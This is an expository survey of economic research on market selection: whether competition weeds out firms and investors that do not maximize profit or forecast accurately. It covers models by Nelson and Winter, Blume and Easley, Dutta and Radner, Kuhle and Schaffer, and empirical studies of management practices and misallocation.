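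Oliver Williamson, who explained the organization of firms by the costs of making and enforcing deals, relied on competition to sort efficient arrangements from inefficient ones. In a passage quoted by Tokumaru, he thought this was plausible over five or ten years. In the example, the better rule's share of capital grows from 1% to 1.1% in ten years, or to 4% if its advantage is enormous. Williamson's timescale would be more reasonable if good arrangements started out common, if bad ones caused outright losses, or if firms copied each other quickly.

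Simulations also suggest that selection is slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports a 1994 study in which Carroll and Harrison modeled competition among organizations whose characteristics never changed, using numbers based on a large body of earlier research. The populations took a very long time to approach their final state, and in many cases stronger strategies failed to displace weaker ones that had gained a foothold early. An industry observed on a given day may therefore still be in the middle of a selection process, and it would be a mistake to assume that every common practice has beaten its alternatives.

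### Routines and search

Winter and Richard Nelson were colleagues at RAND from 1959 to 1961 and again in the late 1960s, when they began to combine Winter's work on selection with Nelson's interest in technology and growth. The result was *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Nelson and Winter replaced the firm that calculates its best action with one that has certain capabilities and decision rules and searches for better ones.

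They called the persistent rules *routines* and compared them to genes. They distinguished three kinds, which a bakery can illustrate:

- **Operating routines** govern daily work with the equipment the firm already has. The bakery mixes dough for 200 loaves at four each morning, and 260 on Saturdays.
- **Investment routines** govern how the firm adds to its equipment. The bakery buys another oven when it has sold out by noon for three months running.
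- **Search routines** change the other routines. Every January the owner drops the loaf that sold worst and tries a new recipe.

In this account, even big strategic decisions follow routines. For example, a company may set its research budget at 6% of sales every year, even though it can't predict what its laboratory will discover.

Routines answer the question that Alchian left open. A routine persists because the firm persists, and it becomes more common when the firm grows, so firms do not have to reproduce. Searching for new routines supplies the variety that selection needs, but it can also interfere with inheritance. If a baker replaced every recipe each morning, yesterday's sales would not help predict tomorrow's. A firm that searches mainly when results are poor avoids this problem because it keeps its profitable routines.

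Routines also come in bundles. Customers and creditors deal with the whole firm, so profits from one excellent routine can cover the losses from several bad ones. A company that runs its warehouses superbly may hire badly, and its profits will finance more of both as it grows. A rival that copies the company may copy its hiring methods too. Winter made this point in 1991, in a passage that Tokumaru quotes against Williamson's use of selection. A firm with low transaction costs might be poor at improving its technology, so an economist cannot infer from a firm's survival that its contracts are efficient.

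Nelson and Winter found conditions under which the as-if argument works. Blume and Easley describe one of their models, in which prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Each decision rule then has a definite rate of profit, whatever the other firms do. The firms whose rule has the highest rate accumulate retained earnings fastest, so their share of the industry's capital approaches 100%. In the steady state, where shares have stopped changing, the industry behaves as if all firms maximized profit, even if no firm has calculated anything.

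The arithmetic is the same as in the example with returns of 5% and 4%, and it has the same weakness. Fixed prices are a reasonable assumption while the firms with the best rule are small. But the argument ends with those firms owning nearly the whole industry, and an industry that changes its methods usually changes the prices it pays and receives. Suppose fuel is cheap and delivery companies with many vans earn more than companies with many cyclists. The van companies grow and buy more fuel, which raises its price. The companies with cyclists may then be more profitable. Winter raised this possibility in 1964, and Nelson and Winter acknowledged in 1982 that a change in market conditions could change which rule was most profitable. They did not work out what would happen in a whole economy.

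### Koopmans's objection

Economists justified the assumption of profit maximization by saying that the market penalizes firms that depart from it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if this penalty is the real basis for believing in maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself", and not the maximization it implies in certain circumstances.

An economist should model how firms grow, shrink, enter and close, and then check whether they end up maximizing profit. Assuming maximization from the start skips the question of whether selection produces it. The two approaches give the same answer if selection always leads to a textbook equilibrium of maximizing firms. Otherwise, the textbook model may describe a state that the economy never reaches.

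Winter took a similar position decades later. He thought economists could use a good theory of the firm to determine when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. He compared the assumption to treating a falling body as if it were in a vacuum, which can be a good approximation for a particular purpose but a bad general theory.

### Growth from retained earnings

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) did what Koopmans had asked for by modeling a whole economy in which prices depend on what firms produce. They used the model to test the survival claim and the market claim separately.

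The model economy has workers, who supply inputs such as labor, and capitalists, who each own one firm. Firms buy inputs in one period and sell their output in the next. They must pay for inputs with retained earnings, because they cannot borrow and capitalists cannot invest in each other's firms. Each firm has a decision rule that turns current prices, future prices and the money available into a production plan. A profit-maximizing firm chooses the most profitable plan it can afford, while other firms may choose less profitable ones. There is no uncertainty, and everyone foresees prices correctly.

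At the end of each period, the owner decides how much revenue to consume and how much to reinvest in the firm. The choice depends partly on the owner's *discount factor*, β, which measures patience. An owner with β = 0.95 values satisfaction next year at 95% of the same satisfaction now.

Take two owners, A and B. Let *R* be the return on the last dollar that each invests, so that *R* = 1.05 if the dollar brings in $1.05 next period. For every period, calculate the ratio

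(β_B × *R*_B) / (β_A × *R*_A)

and multiply the ratios for all the periods so far. Blume and Easley proved that if this running product approaches zero, then B's share of the economy's capital approaches zero too, and so does B's consumption. The proof also needs some technical conditions, mainly that people want consumption more and more urgently as they get close to having none.

If A and B are equally patient and earn 5% and 4%, each ratio is about 0.99. The product of these ratios approaches zero over time, so B's share of the capital does too. This happens even if both owners reinvest the same fraction of revenue, B never goes bankrupt, and B's owner saves the best amount given the rule the firm follows.

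Friedman's claim about survival follows if A maximizes profit, both owners are equally patient, and A's firm is consistently more profitable. This means that A never earns less than B would on the same amount of money, and earns more by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many periods. Blume and Easley also had to assume that the non-maximizer does not get higher returns as it invests more. The two firms can be in different industries.

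Patience can reverse the result. Suppose A earns 5% with β = 0.95, while B earns 4% with β = 0.97. Then β × *R* is about 0.998 for A and 1.009 for B, so A disappears. The owner of the better firm consumes too much of its profit for the firm to keep up. If impatient people owned all the maximizing firms, selection could remove those firms.

A firm can also survive because nobody else makes its product. If two equally patient owners each run the only firm in their line of business, neither firm can vanish, however badly it is managed. As a firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm is profitable again. In this model, then, there is good reason to exclude isolated monopolies from the selection argument, as Enke did.

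### When growth changes prices

The survival claim therefore holds under the stated conditions, but the market claim does not. The economy need not end up as it would in a textbook model of profit-maximizing firms. Blume and Easley showed that the market claim can fail even in an economy where both firms maximize profit from the beginning, so there are no bad firms to remove.

The two products are cups and saucers. From one unit of input, the first firm makes 1 cup and 0.1 saucers, and the second makes 1 saucer and almost no cups. People want the two together, so the price of cups falls sharply if there are too many. There is one division of capital between the firms at which both break even and the economy produces the right mix. If the economy reaches that division, it stays there, and the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody could be better off without someone else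 being worse off.

But the economy may never get there. Suppose the first firm has slightly too much capital. It makes too many cups, their price drops and the firm takes a loss. The second firm makes a large profit on scarce saucers and reinvests it. Next period there are too many saucers, so the second firm takes a loss and the first makes a profit.

Blume and Easley's equations imply that these swings die out if a 1% rise in the supply of cups relative to saucers lowers the relative price of cups by less than about 2.5%. If the price falls by more than that, the economy settles into a permanent cycle of good and bad periods, and with still stronger price responses the cycles become longer and then chaotic. For example, if the price falls by 4%, the first firm's balanced share of capital is 53%, but starting it at 60% leads to shares of 40%, 81%, 33% and 91% in the next four periods.

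Each firm does the best it can with the money it has, and its owner knows that next period's price will be bad. But the owner has no other firm to invest in, and in these examples every owner reinvests a constant fraction of revenue. The surviving firms all maximize profit, but the economy still produces the wrong mix of goods.

With four firms, selection can even favor the wrong technology. In another example, the firms produce the following from one unit of input:

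| Firm | Cups | Saucers | Cups × saucers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.210 |

Firms 3 and 4 waste inputs. Giving 90% of firm 3's input to firm 1 and 10% to firm 2 would produce 0.905 cups and 0.19 saucers, more of both than firm 3 makes. Similarly, splitting firm 4's input 30–70 between firms 1 and 2 would beat firm 4's output. An efficient economy would therefore use only firms 1 and 2. The economy reaches that outcome when prices respond mildly to supply. But Blume and Easley found that when prices respond strongly enough, firms 1 and 2 disappear and only the wasteful firms remain.

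The last column of the table suggests why. If prices swing so far that only cups are worth anything in one period and only saucers in the next, a firm's capital is multiplied first by its output of cups and then by its output of saucers, apart from prices, which are the same for every firm. Firms 3 and 4 do better over the two periods than firms 1 and 2 because they make a more even mix. Firms 1 and 2 specialize, so they earn more in their good periods, but not enough to make up for their losses in the bad ones.

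If firms 1 and 2 merged, the new company could divide its capital between the two technologies as prices required, and by the theorem it would drive out firms 3 and 4. As separate firms, they cannot do this. New firms don't solve the problem either. In a simulation that began with only firms 3 and 4, an entrepreneur who discovered firm 1's technology and started with a third of the economy's capital lost all of it.

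These examples depend on people being very unwilling to substitute one product for the other. The four-firm economy ends up with only wasteful firms when a 1% rise in relative supply lowers the relative price by about 8.6% or more. That might be realistic for cups and saucers, but extreme for most pairs of products. The examples also assume a total lack of outside finance, which is unusual. Blume and Easley proved that the survival of maximizers does not guarantee an efficient economy, but their examples are not evidence that real economies cycle like this.

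### When investors pay for the losses

Outside finance could solve this problem if capitalists were free to invest in any firm, moved their money out of cup making before a glut, and refused to fund firms that wasted their inputs. Blume and Easley added a market for loans and for investment in firms, and found that the result depended on what investors believed.

If every investor forecasts correctly, and each technology has at least one firm that maximizes profit with it, investors give no money to non-maximizing firms, which therefore never operate. The economy is efficient from the start, but competition has not selected anything, because the non-maximizing firms never got to compete. The argument now assumes rational investors instead of rational firms.

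When investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on the wealth of the investors whose beliefs lead them to fund it. In one example, Blume and Easley added a third firm to the cups-and-saucers economy, which makes only 80% as much as the second firm from the same inputs. An investor with mistaken beliefs always puts 87.5% of his savings into the first firm and 12.5% into the third. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, and divides her savings between the two efficient firms.

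She ends up with all the wealth only if she starts with more than about 99.94% of it. Otherwise her share keeps moving within a range of roughly 38% to 71%, and the wasteful firm gets new money every period. Her share falls at the start because her forecasts would be correct only in an economy without the mistaken investor. When she has slightly less than all the wealth, she puts too little into the first firm, so cups become scarce and that firm's return rises. The mistaken investor has most of his money there, and he gains more from the higher return than he loses on the third firm.

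Blume and Easley chose the second investor's way of dividing her money to produce this result, and they noted that other ways could let her take over from any starting point. The example shows that investors who pay for a firm's losses need not run out of money, since they may be earning enough on something else, but it does not show how often bad investors keep bad firms going.

In Blume and Easley's examples, the rational investor wins if she can forecast correctly no matter what the other investors do. Suppose one investor backs only non-maximizing firms and another always forecasts correctly. If they are equally patient and have the same attitude to risk, the first investor's share of wealth shrinks toward zero, and the non-maximizing firms lose their funding. But mistaken beliefs can survive if they lead to good investments. An investor who knows the true return on one maximizing firm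 and underestimates the returns on all the others will put everything into that firm, and can do as well as someone who understands the whole economy.

Blume and Easley thought that the rational investor in these examples had to know too much. If the mistaken investor moves all his money to a different firm every 13th period, she has to anticipate each move and shift her own money to offset it exactly, or her forecasts will be wrong. They objected that assuming such an investor exists leaves unexplained how anyone could learn so much about the economy, including the habits of its most foolish investors.

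## Why survivors may not be profit maximizers

Blume and Easley's theorem about profit-maximizing firms assumes an economy without uncertainty. When results depend on luck, the plan with the highest expected profit can lead to a year bad enough to close the firm, which then can't benefit from any good years that might have followed. A firm may therefore have to give up some expected profit to improve its chances of survival.

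### Owners who take the money out

When earnings are uncertain and spread over many years, it isn't obvious what a firm's profit is. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, considered adding up all the earnings a firm can expect, discounted at the rate of interest because later money is worth less. But a firm that maximized this sum would never pay its owners anything, since payments bring bankruptcy closer and do nothing to raise earnings. They therefore defined profit as the expected discounted value of what the owners withdraw:

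Profit = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*W*(*t*) ]

Here *W*(*t*) is the total withdrawn by time *t*, *r* is the interest rate and *T* is when the firm runs out of money and closes.

In the model, a firm holds a reserve. Earnings add to it, losses and withdrawals reduce it, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Dutta and Radner proved that the most profitable policy is to withdraw nothing while the reserve is below a certain level, *b\**, and to withdraw any excess above it. A dollar left in the firm makes bankruptcy less likely, but it helps less when the reserve is already large. At *b\** the extra safety is worth exactly a dollar to the owners, so they take any further dollars out.

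Because of this cap, the firm is sure to fail eventually. However high *b\** is, there is some chance that a run of losses will use up the whole reserve before it recovers, and the firm faces this risk again each time it returns to *b\**.

Suppose that two firms each start with $1.2 million and earn $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $300,000. The interest rate is 5%, but the reserves themselves earn no interest. Firm A maximizes profit, which by Dutta and Radner's formulas means capping its reserve at about $1.2 million. Firm B pays its owners a steady $80,000 a year and keeps the rest. The chance that a firm like B never fails is

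1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

where *m* is average yearly earnings, *w* the yearly payment, *y* the starting reserve and *s* the variance of yearly earnings. For firm B this comes to 41%.

| Years | Chance that A is still open | Chance that B is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 58% |
| 100 | 12% | 50% |
| 200 | 1% | 45% |
| Forever | 0% | 41% |

Firm A lasts about 48 years on average, but its owners' expected payments are worth $2 million at the start, compared with $1.26 million for Firm B's owners. Firm A fails because its owners prefer taking the money to having a safer firm.

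Friedman's argument might still hold if investors refused to finance firms like B, so Dutta and Radner added a capital market in which investors put money into any firm that offers the going return. In the example, A could offer investors up to $1.67 of present value for each dollar in its starting reserve, and B could offer up to $1.05. If the going return is $1.04, both firms can raise money. Investors would finance only profit maximizers if the going return were the most the best firm could pay, but this would require enough equally good firms to absorb all the money available.

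Otherwise, an entrepreneur with an unusually good business has money left over after paying investors. He can follow A's policy, pay investors what A would have paid them, and keep the remainder in the firm. When the losses that would have ruined A arrive, his firm may still have money.

Even if new firms kept opening, hardly any firms would be maximizing profit in the long run. If one firm of each kind opened every year, the number of A firms would settle at about 48, while the number of B firms would eventually grow by about 41 a century. Dutta and Radner found that the selection argument works in their model only if others can copy the best technology instantly and without limit.

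This is the opposite of what Friedman claimed about survival, but it depends on there being no takeovers. Someone who bought firm B at the start for $1.3 million and adopted A's policy would own a firm worth $2 million. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of the model, and thought the threat of a takeover might limit how much firms hoard reserves without ending the hoarding. They also assumed that a firm with no money left has to close. If investors refinanced the maximizer every time it ran out of money, it would survive, although Dutta and Radner argued that investors would eventually stop if each rescue cost more than the last.

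Whether profit maximizers prevail also depends on whether one counts firms or money. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the great majority, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner's result does not contradict Nelson and Winter, who counted profit as earnings rather than withdrawals, because a firm that maximizes earnings and keeps them has no reason to cap its reserve.

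### Average wealth and typical wealth

A firm that reinvests everything can also ruin itself by maximizing expected profit. Suppose it can put any fraction of its money into each of a series of ventures. Each venture has a 60% chance of doubling the money put in and a 40% chance of losing it all.

If the firm stakes a fraction *f*, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. On average, each round multiplies wealth by

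0.6(1 + *f*) + 0.4(1 − *f*) = 1 + 0.2*f*

Expected wealth is highest when *f* is 1, so a firm that maximizes it stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, the firm's expected wealth is 6.2 times its starting wealth. But it has to win all ten rounds to have anything, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average is high only because the six firms in a thousand that survive have 1,024 times their original money.

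Over many rounds, a firm wins about 60% of the time. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

which is highest when *f* is 0.2. A firm that stakes 20% grows by about 2% a round. The table shows what happens to $100 after 100 rounds, where typical wealth means the result of exactly 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake each round | Expected wealth | Typical wealth |
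|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

At a stake of 40%, the typical firm ends up with less than it started with, although every venture was favorable.

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the stake with the highest long-run growth rate. This is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Over enough rounds, a firm that follows the rule will almost certainly overtake one that always stakes a different fraction.

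If Friedman meant average money by "expected returns", the example counts against him, since the firm with the highest expected return is nearly certain to disappear. If he meant average utility, selection favors one attitude to risk, and an owner may have good reasons to prefer a different one. For instance, someone who owns shares in a thousand such firms, whose ventures succeed or fail independently, might want every firm to stake everything. After ten rounds about six firms would be left, but together they would be worth about six times what she paid for all thousand.

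### Bets between investors

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a financial market the odds depend on what everyone else buys. Economists often study this with *Arrow securities*, contracts that each pay $1 if one event happens. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and there is one contract for heads and one for tails. In 1992 Blume and Easley considered traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth. Among them, a trader who puts 60% of his savings into heads and 40% into tails, whatever the prices, eventually owns everything. This rule again maximizes expected logarithmic wealth.

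If nobody follows this rule, the trader with the most accurate beliefs can lose. Suppose one trader knows that the chance of heads is 60% but likes risk, and always puts 90% of her savings into heads and 10% into tails. Another wrongly thinks the chance of heads is 70% and divides his savings 70–30. Each toss of heads multiplies her wealth relative to his by 9/7, and each toss of tails multiplies it by 1/3. After ten tosses with six heads, her wealth relative to his has fallen to about a twentieth of what it was, because his bets are closer to the true odds than hers.

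Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and the others lose their influence. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with *complete markets*, where people can trade income in any possible future for income in any other. In these economies, whether someone survives depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

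Accurate traders win because the others sell them claims to income in the outcomes that actually occur. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, but one trader thinks the chance is 70%. She regards about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses as practically impossible, so she gives up her income in that case for more income if there are about 700. When about 600 heads come up, she has almost nothing left.

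For repeated independent events like these, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*:

index = ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here β is the discount factor, *p* is the true probability of each event and *q* is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. A trader with a lower index than any other trader in the market eventually vanishes.

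| Believed chance of heads | β | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 70% | 0.97 | −0.053 |
| 70% | 0.98 | −0.043 |

The accurate trader outlasts the first mistaken trader but loses to the second, whose patience makes up for his error. If the economy's total income is constant, the price of the heads contract then approaches 70 cents, whereas accurate traders would set it at 60.

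Selection can be slow here too. In Blume and Easley's simplest case, where traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If two such traders start with equal wealth and put the probability at 60% and 70%, the contract starts at 65 cents. The accurate trader needs about 200 tosses to own 99% of their combined wealth.

These are the results about uncertainty most favorable to Friedman. They still require complete markets, equally patient traders and a limit on the economy's total income, and they concern investors' forecasts, not whether firms maximize profit. They also require at least one trader to have correct beliefs. Otherwise, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth takes over and prices stay wrong.

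Blume and Easley also found that, among traders who learn, those with fewer unknowns to estimate outlast those with more because they learn faster. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) shows with a counterexample that one theorem in the 2006 paper is wrong. The theorem gave a condition for traders to vanish when they learn and may differ in patience. The paper's main result has lasted, and *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) still relies on it for equally patient traders in complete markets, though it lists many exceptions.

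### When better forecasts lose

Most businesses operate in markets that are far from complete. A baker can't buy a contract that pays out if a rival's new shop fails. Blume and Easley show with a small example how much this can matter. Two investors buy an asset that always doubles their money. One knows this, while the other always expects it to triple. They are equally patient, and both are the kind of people who save more when they expect higher returns. The optimist therefore saves more, and in period *t* the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth is

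1 / (1 + 1.5^(*t* − 1))

The accurate investor's share of the wealth falls from half to 2.5% by the tenth period. The optimist is wrong every time, but his mistake makes him save, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against him. If they could trade a contract that paid only when the asset doubled, the optimist would lose money on it every period. In a more elaborate version of the example, opening the missing market removes the optimist.

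Blume and Easley designed this example to favor optimistic traders, but Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, found more generally that incomplete markets select a range of beliefs, including some inaccurate ones, however patient the traders are. Mistaken investors who survive in such a market can keep financing the firms they wrongly believe in.

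Attitudes to risk matter again if the economy grows without limit, even when markets are complete. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012), growth favors investors who are less averse to risk, after accounting for how strongly they compare their own consumption with the general standard of living. The paper also shows that an investor who wrongly dismisses a public signal about growth as noise can outlast one who trusts it too much. Muraviev still saw his results as largely confirming market selection, and when investors differed only in their forecasts of average growth, the most accurate one won.

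Beliefs may also affect the events they predict. In an example by Norman, one consumer thinks that state 0 has a 60% chance in each period, and the other thinks that state 1 does. Whichever state the market on average expects then has a 60% chance. The market expects the state favored by the consumer who starts with more wealth, so that consumer is right and, on average, becomes even richer. The market therefore selects accurate beliefs, but the early distribution of wealth determines which beliefs are accurate.

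### Failing together

In the arguments so far, each firm or investor survives or fails separately. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, asks what happens when everyone who reasons well reaches the same conclusion. He imagines two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. All rational passengers board the sound ferry, while irrational passengers board either one. If the sound ferry sinks in a freak accident, every rational passenger drowns, but some irrational passengers are on the other ferry.

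In each round of Kuhle's model, entrepreneurs choose between technologies A and B. Only one technology works, and everyone who chose the other goes out of business. A is more likely to work, so rational entrepreneurs always choose it. Other entrepreneurs choose A only some of the time, each deciding independently.

Suppose A works in 90% of rounds, B works in the rest, and entrepreneurs who choose wrongly are eliminated. One group of 1,000 entrepreneurs always chooses A, while each member of a second group of 1,000 chooses A with a probability of 90% and B otherwise. Each entrepreneur has a 35% chance of lasting ten rounds in the first group and a 14% chance in the second. But if B works in exactly one of the ten rounds, the whole first group is eliminated, while about 39 members of the second survive. Kuhle proved that, over time, the rational group, which always chooses A, disappears with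 probability 1, while some members of every mixed group survive.

The same reasoning applies to fund managers. In Kuhle's second model, rational managers all hold the same diversified portfolio because it gives each the best chance of avoiding a ruinous loss. A severe enough crash closes all their funds at once. Some managers who put everything into one randomly chosen asset survive because their asset happened to do well. Any group whose members choose alike has this weakness, and many AI agents built on the same AI model might choose alike.

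Kuhle's proof requires infinitely many entrepreneurs of each type, so that some always remain. With 1,000, the mixed group dies out too, because nobody replaces those who fail. In the example, the rational group now has the better odds of lasting 75 rounds. The chance that the entire rational group is left is 0.037%, while the chance that anyone in the mixed group is left is at most 0.034%.

Blume and Easley had already made this objection to a 1991 argument by J. Bradford De Long and his colleagues. De Long's group argued that badly informed traders could prosper collectively even though each one's share of wealth eventually falls, because a lucky few would always be growing fast enough. Blume and Easley replied that this works only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does. If the number of traders is fixed, eventually none of them will still be lucky enough to grow that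 fast.

Kuhle's point is stronger if successful entrepreneurs expand or others copy them, so that survivors replace those who fail. A single round in which B works still removes everyone who always chose A. Of the remaining types, the one that chooses A exactly 90% of the time grows fastest in the long run, for the same reason that the best bettor on the coin put 60% on heads. Always choosing A would give each entrepreneur a better chance of surviving, but a practice lasts longer if its followers don't all make the same choice.

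Prices could also give rational entrepreneurs a reason to differ. If everyone else chooses A and B turns out to be right, a firm that chose B has the market to itself and can charge high prices, so some profit maximizers might choose B. They have no such incentive in Kuhle's basic model, because each entrepreneur cares only about surviving and has the same chance of surviving whatever the others do. The model therefore best suits industries where being the exception earns little, or where nobody has thought of the rare event.

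### Hurting a rival more than oneself

A firm can also improve its position by harming its competitors. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, a firm that gives up some profit can become more likely to survive than its profit-maximizing rivals if doing so reduces their profits by more than its own. He called this behavior "spiteful".

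Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each produces 33.3 units, neither can earn more by changing its own output. The table shows what happens if the first firm raises its output to 50.

| First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
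| 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 833 | 556 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the first firm expands, its profit falls by 278 and its rival's falls by 556. If the rival then maximizes its profit, it cuts its output to 25, as the third row shows, and earns half as much as the first firm. The first firm now earns more than it did at the start, although it is not maximizing, since it could earn still more by producing 37.5 units instead of 50.

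Whether this removes the maximizer depends on what a firm needs to stay in business. In the example, both firms still make money and would pass Alchian's test. Suppose each also pays 600 in rent. At 33.3 units each, both firms make 511 after rent. If the first expands to 50 units and the second doesn't react, the first makes 233 and the second loses 44. If the losses continue until the second firm closes, the first will have the market to itself and make 1,900.

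A farsighted profit maximizer might do the same thing, giving up 278 a period for the prospect of a monopoly. Schaffer's result therefore counts most clearly against the claim that selection favors firms that maximize their current profit. The result also requires market power, so it is not a problem for Friedman's argument in an industry with many small firms. A raspberry farm that grows far too much hardly affects the price, so its neighbors lose almost nothing. But Enke's exception for isolated monopolies is too narrow, because the argument can also fail in an industry with two or three large firms.

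Relative success also matters when firms copy each other. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo analyzed firms that imitate whichever competitor earned the most and occasionally try something at random. In the example without rent, both firms get the same price, so the one that sells more earns more as long as the price is above zero. If one firm tries 50 units, it earns 833 while the other earns 556, so the other copies it. The price then drops to zero and neither earns anything. If one firm later tries 25 units, it earns 625 but its rival earns 1,250, so it copies the rival and goes back to 50.

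Vega-Redondo proved that, in the long run, such firms spend almost all their time at the output where price equals marginal cost (zero in this example). This is the textbook result for a competitive industry of profit-maximizing firms, so the market claim holds. But each firm could earn more by producing less, and it doesn't because it judges an output by whether the firm that produced it earned the most.

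## How strongly markets select among real firms

Firms that make the same thing differ greatly in productivity. If selection worked quickly, these differences would soon narrow, because the inefficient firms would shrink or close. In *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?*, Bloom and Van Reenen cite a study by Chad Syverson of American factories in narrow industries, such as bakeries and tortilla makers. Plants at the 90th percentile produced four times as much per employee as plants at the 10th, and differences in equipment and other inputs accounted for only half of the gap.

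Defenders of profit maximization usually reply to such figures that an apparent mistake may be a sensible response to a cost the researcher can't see. A bakery may produce little per worker because its ovens are old, but new ones might cost more than they would save. This reply is often right, but it could excuse any behavior, so a study of firms' mistakes needs a way to check for hidden costs.

### Badly managed firms

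*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) studied 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracked production and how it promoted employees. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet the sample had a long tail of extremely badly managed firms that were still in business.

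Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where family firms passed control to the eldest son. Bloom and Van Reenen calculated that these two factors accounted for about half of the tail of badly managed firms. Enke would have expected bad management to persist where competition was weak. Passing control to the eldest son fits the hidden-cost reply, in a way, since a father may know that his son is a poor manager and want him to have the firm anyway. The father is then giving up profit for something he values more, and the firm stays in business despite it.

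According to PEDL (2017), a research program on private firms in poorer countries, the survey has since grown to more than 12,000 firms in 35 countries, and firms with higher scores still tend to increase sales faster and survive longer. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that older firms have higher scores that vary less, and that the link between good management and size is stronger where there is more competition. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) report a similar pattern for countries with more open markets. Selection would produce these patterns if badly managed firms closed young and well-managed ones grew. But firms may also learn as they age, so older firms could score higher even if none had closed.

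The surveys also can't show that better management would raise profits. Good practices take money and managers' time, and a firm might adopt them because it is already successful. Testing this requires changing management practices at some firms but not others.

### An experiment in Indian textiles

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran an experiment with large Indian textile firms. It ran from 2008 to 2011 with 17 firms, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Consultants diagnosed problems at every plant in the experiment but gave free help fixing them only to randomly chosen plants.

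According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, defects at the plants that got help fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year, and annual profit by about $325,000. The consultants estimated that they would normally have charged around $250,000, so a firm paying full price would have recovered the cost in about nine months.

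This experiment is the best answer to the hidden-cost reply in the research on management. Random assignment rules out that successful firms chose to manage themselves better, and the gain in profit was large compared with the price of the advice. But the sample was small and came from one industry.

Bloom and his colleagues concluded that the owners had mainly lacked information. NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a summary of the research, says that many firms had not heard of the practices and that others did not realize how much they would help. A defender of maximization could say that such owners were doing their best with what they knew, since nobody can judge whether a consultant is worth $250,000 without knowing roughly what the consultant will do. But a lack of information does not fully explain the owners' choices, because plants that received only the diagnosis typically did not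 adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business either. The researchers attributed this to limits on managers' time, which made it hard for better firms to expand. If an owner has to watch every mill himself, he can't open five more and take his rivals' customers, however well he runs the first. The firms that received help opened more plants within three years, which suggests that better management eased this limit.

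### Labor and capital in the wrong plants

Suppose one more worker would add $10 a day to revenue at one cotton mill and $30 at another. Moving a worker from the first mill to the second would raise their combined revenue by $20 a day without any new technology. If nothing prevented it, the second mill would keep hiring until the gap closed.

Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, measured such gaps between plants within narrow industries in China, India and the United States. American plants have gaps too, so Hsieh and Klenow used those as the benchmark. They calculated that if the gaps in China and India were only as wide as the American ones, the same labor and capital could produce 30–50% more in China and 40–60% more in India.

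These are large amounts even compared with the differences between rich and poor countries. In lecture slides, Klenow (2022) shows that American manufacturing produced 2.3 times as much from given inputs as Chinese manufacturing in 1998, and 2.6 times as much as Indian manufacturing in 1994. By his figures, narrowing the gaps to the American level would have cut these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.9. Klenow adds that the most efficient plants tend to be the ones where extra labor and capital would earn the most, especially in developing countries, which means that these plants had not grown enough.

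Using the United States as the benchmark corrects for hidden costs and recording errors that are equally large in every country, but not for differences between countries, such as if Indian records are worse than American ones or moving a factory is more expensive in China. Klenow notes that many of the gaps last for years, which makes random errors a less likely explanation, but lasting differences in technology could also produce such gaps.

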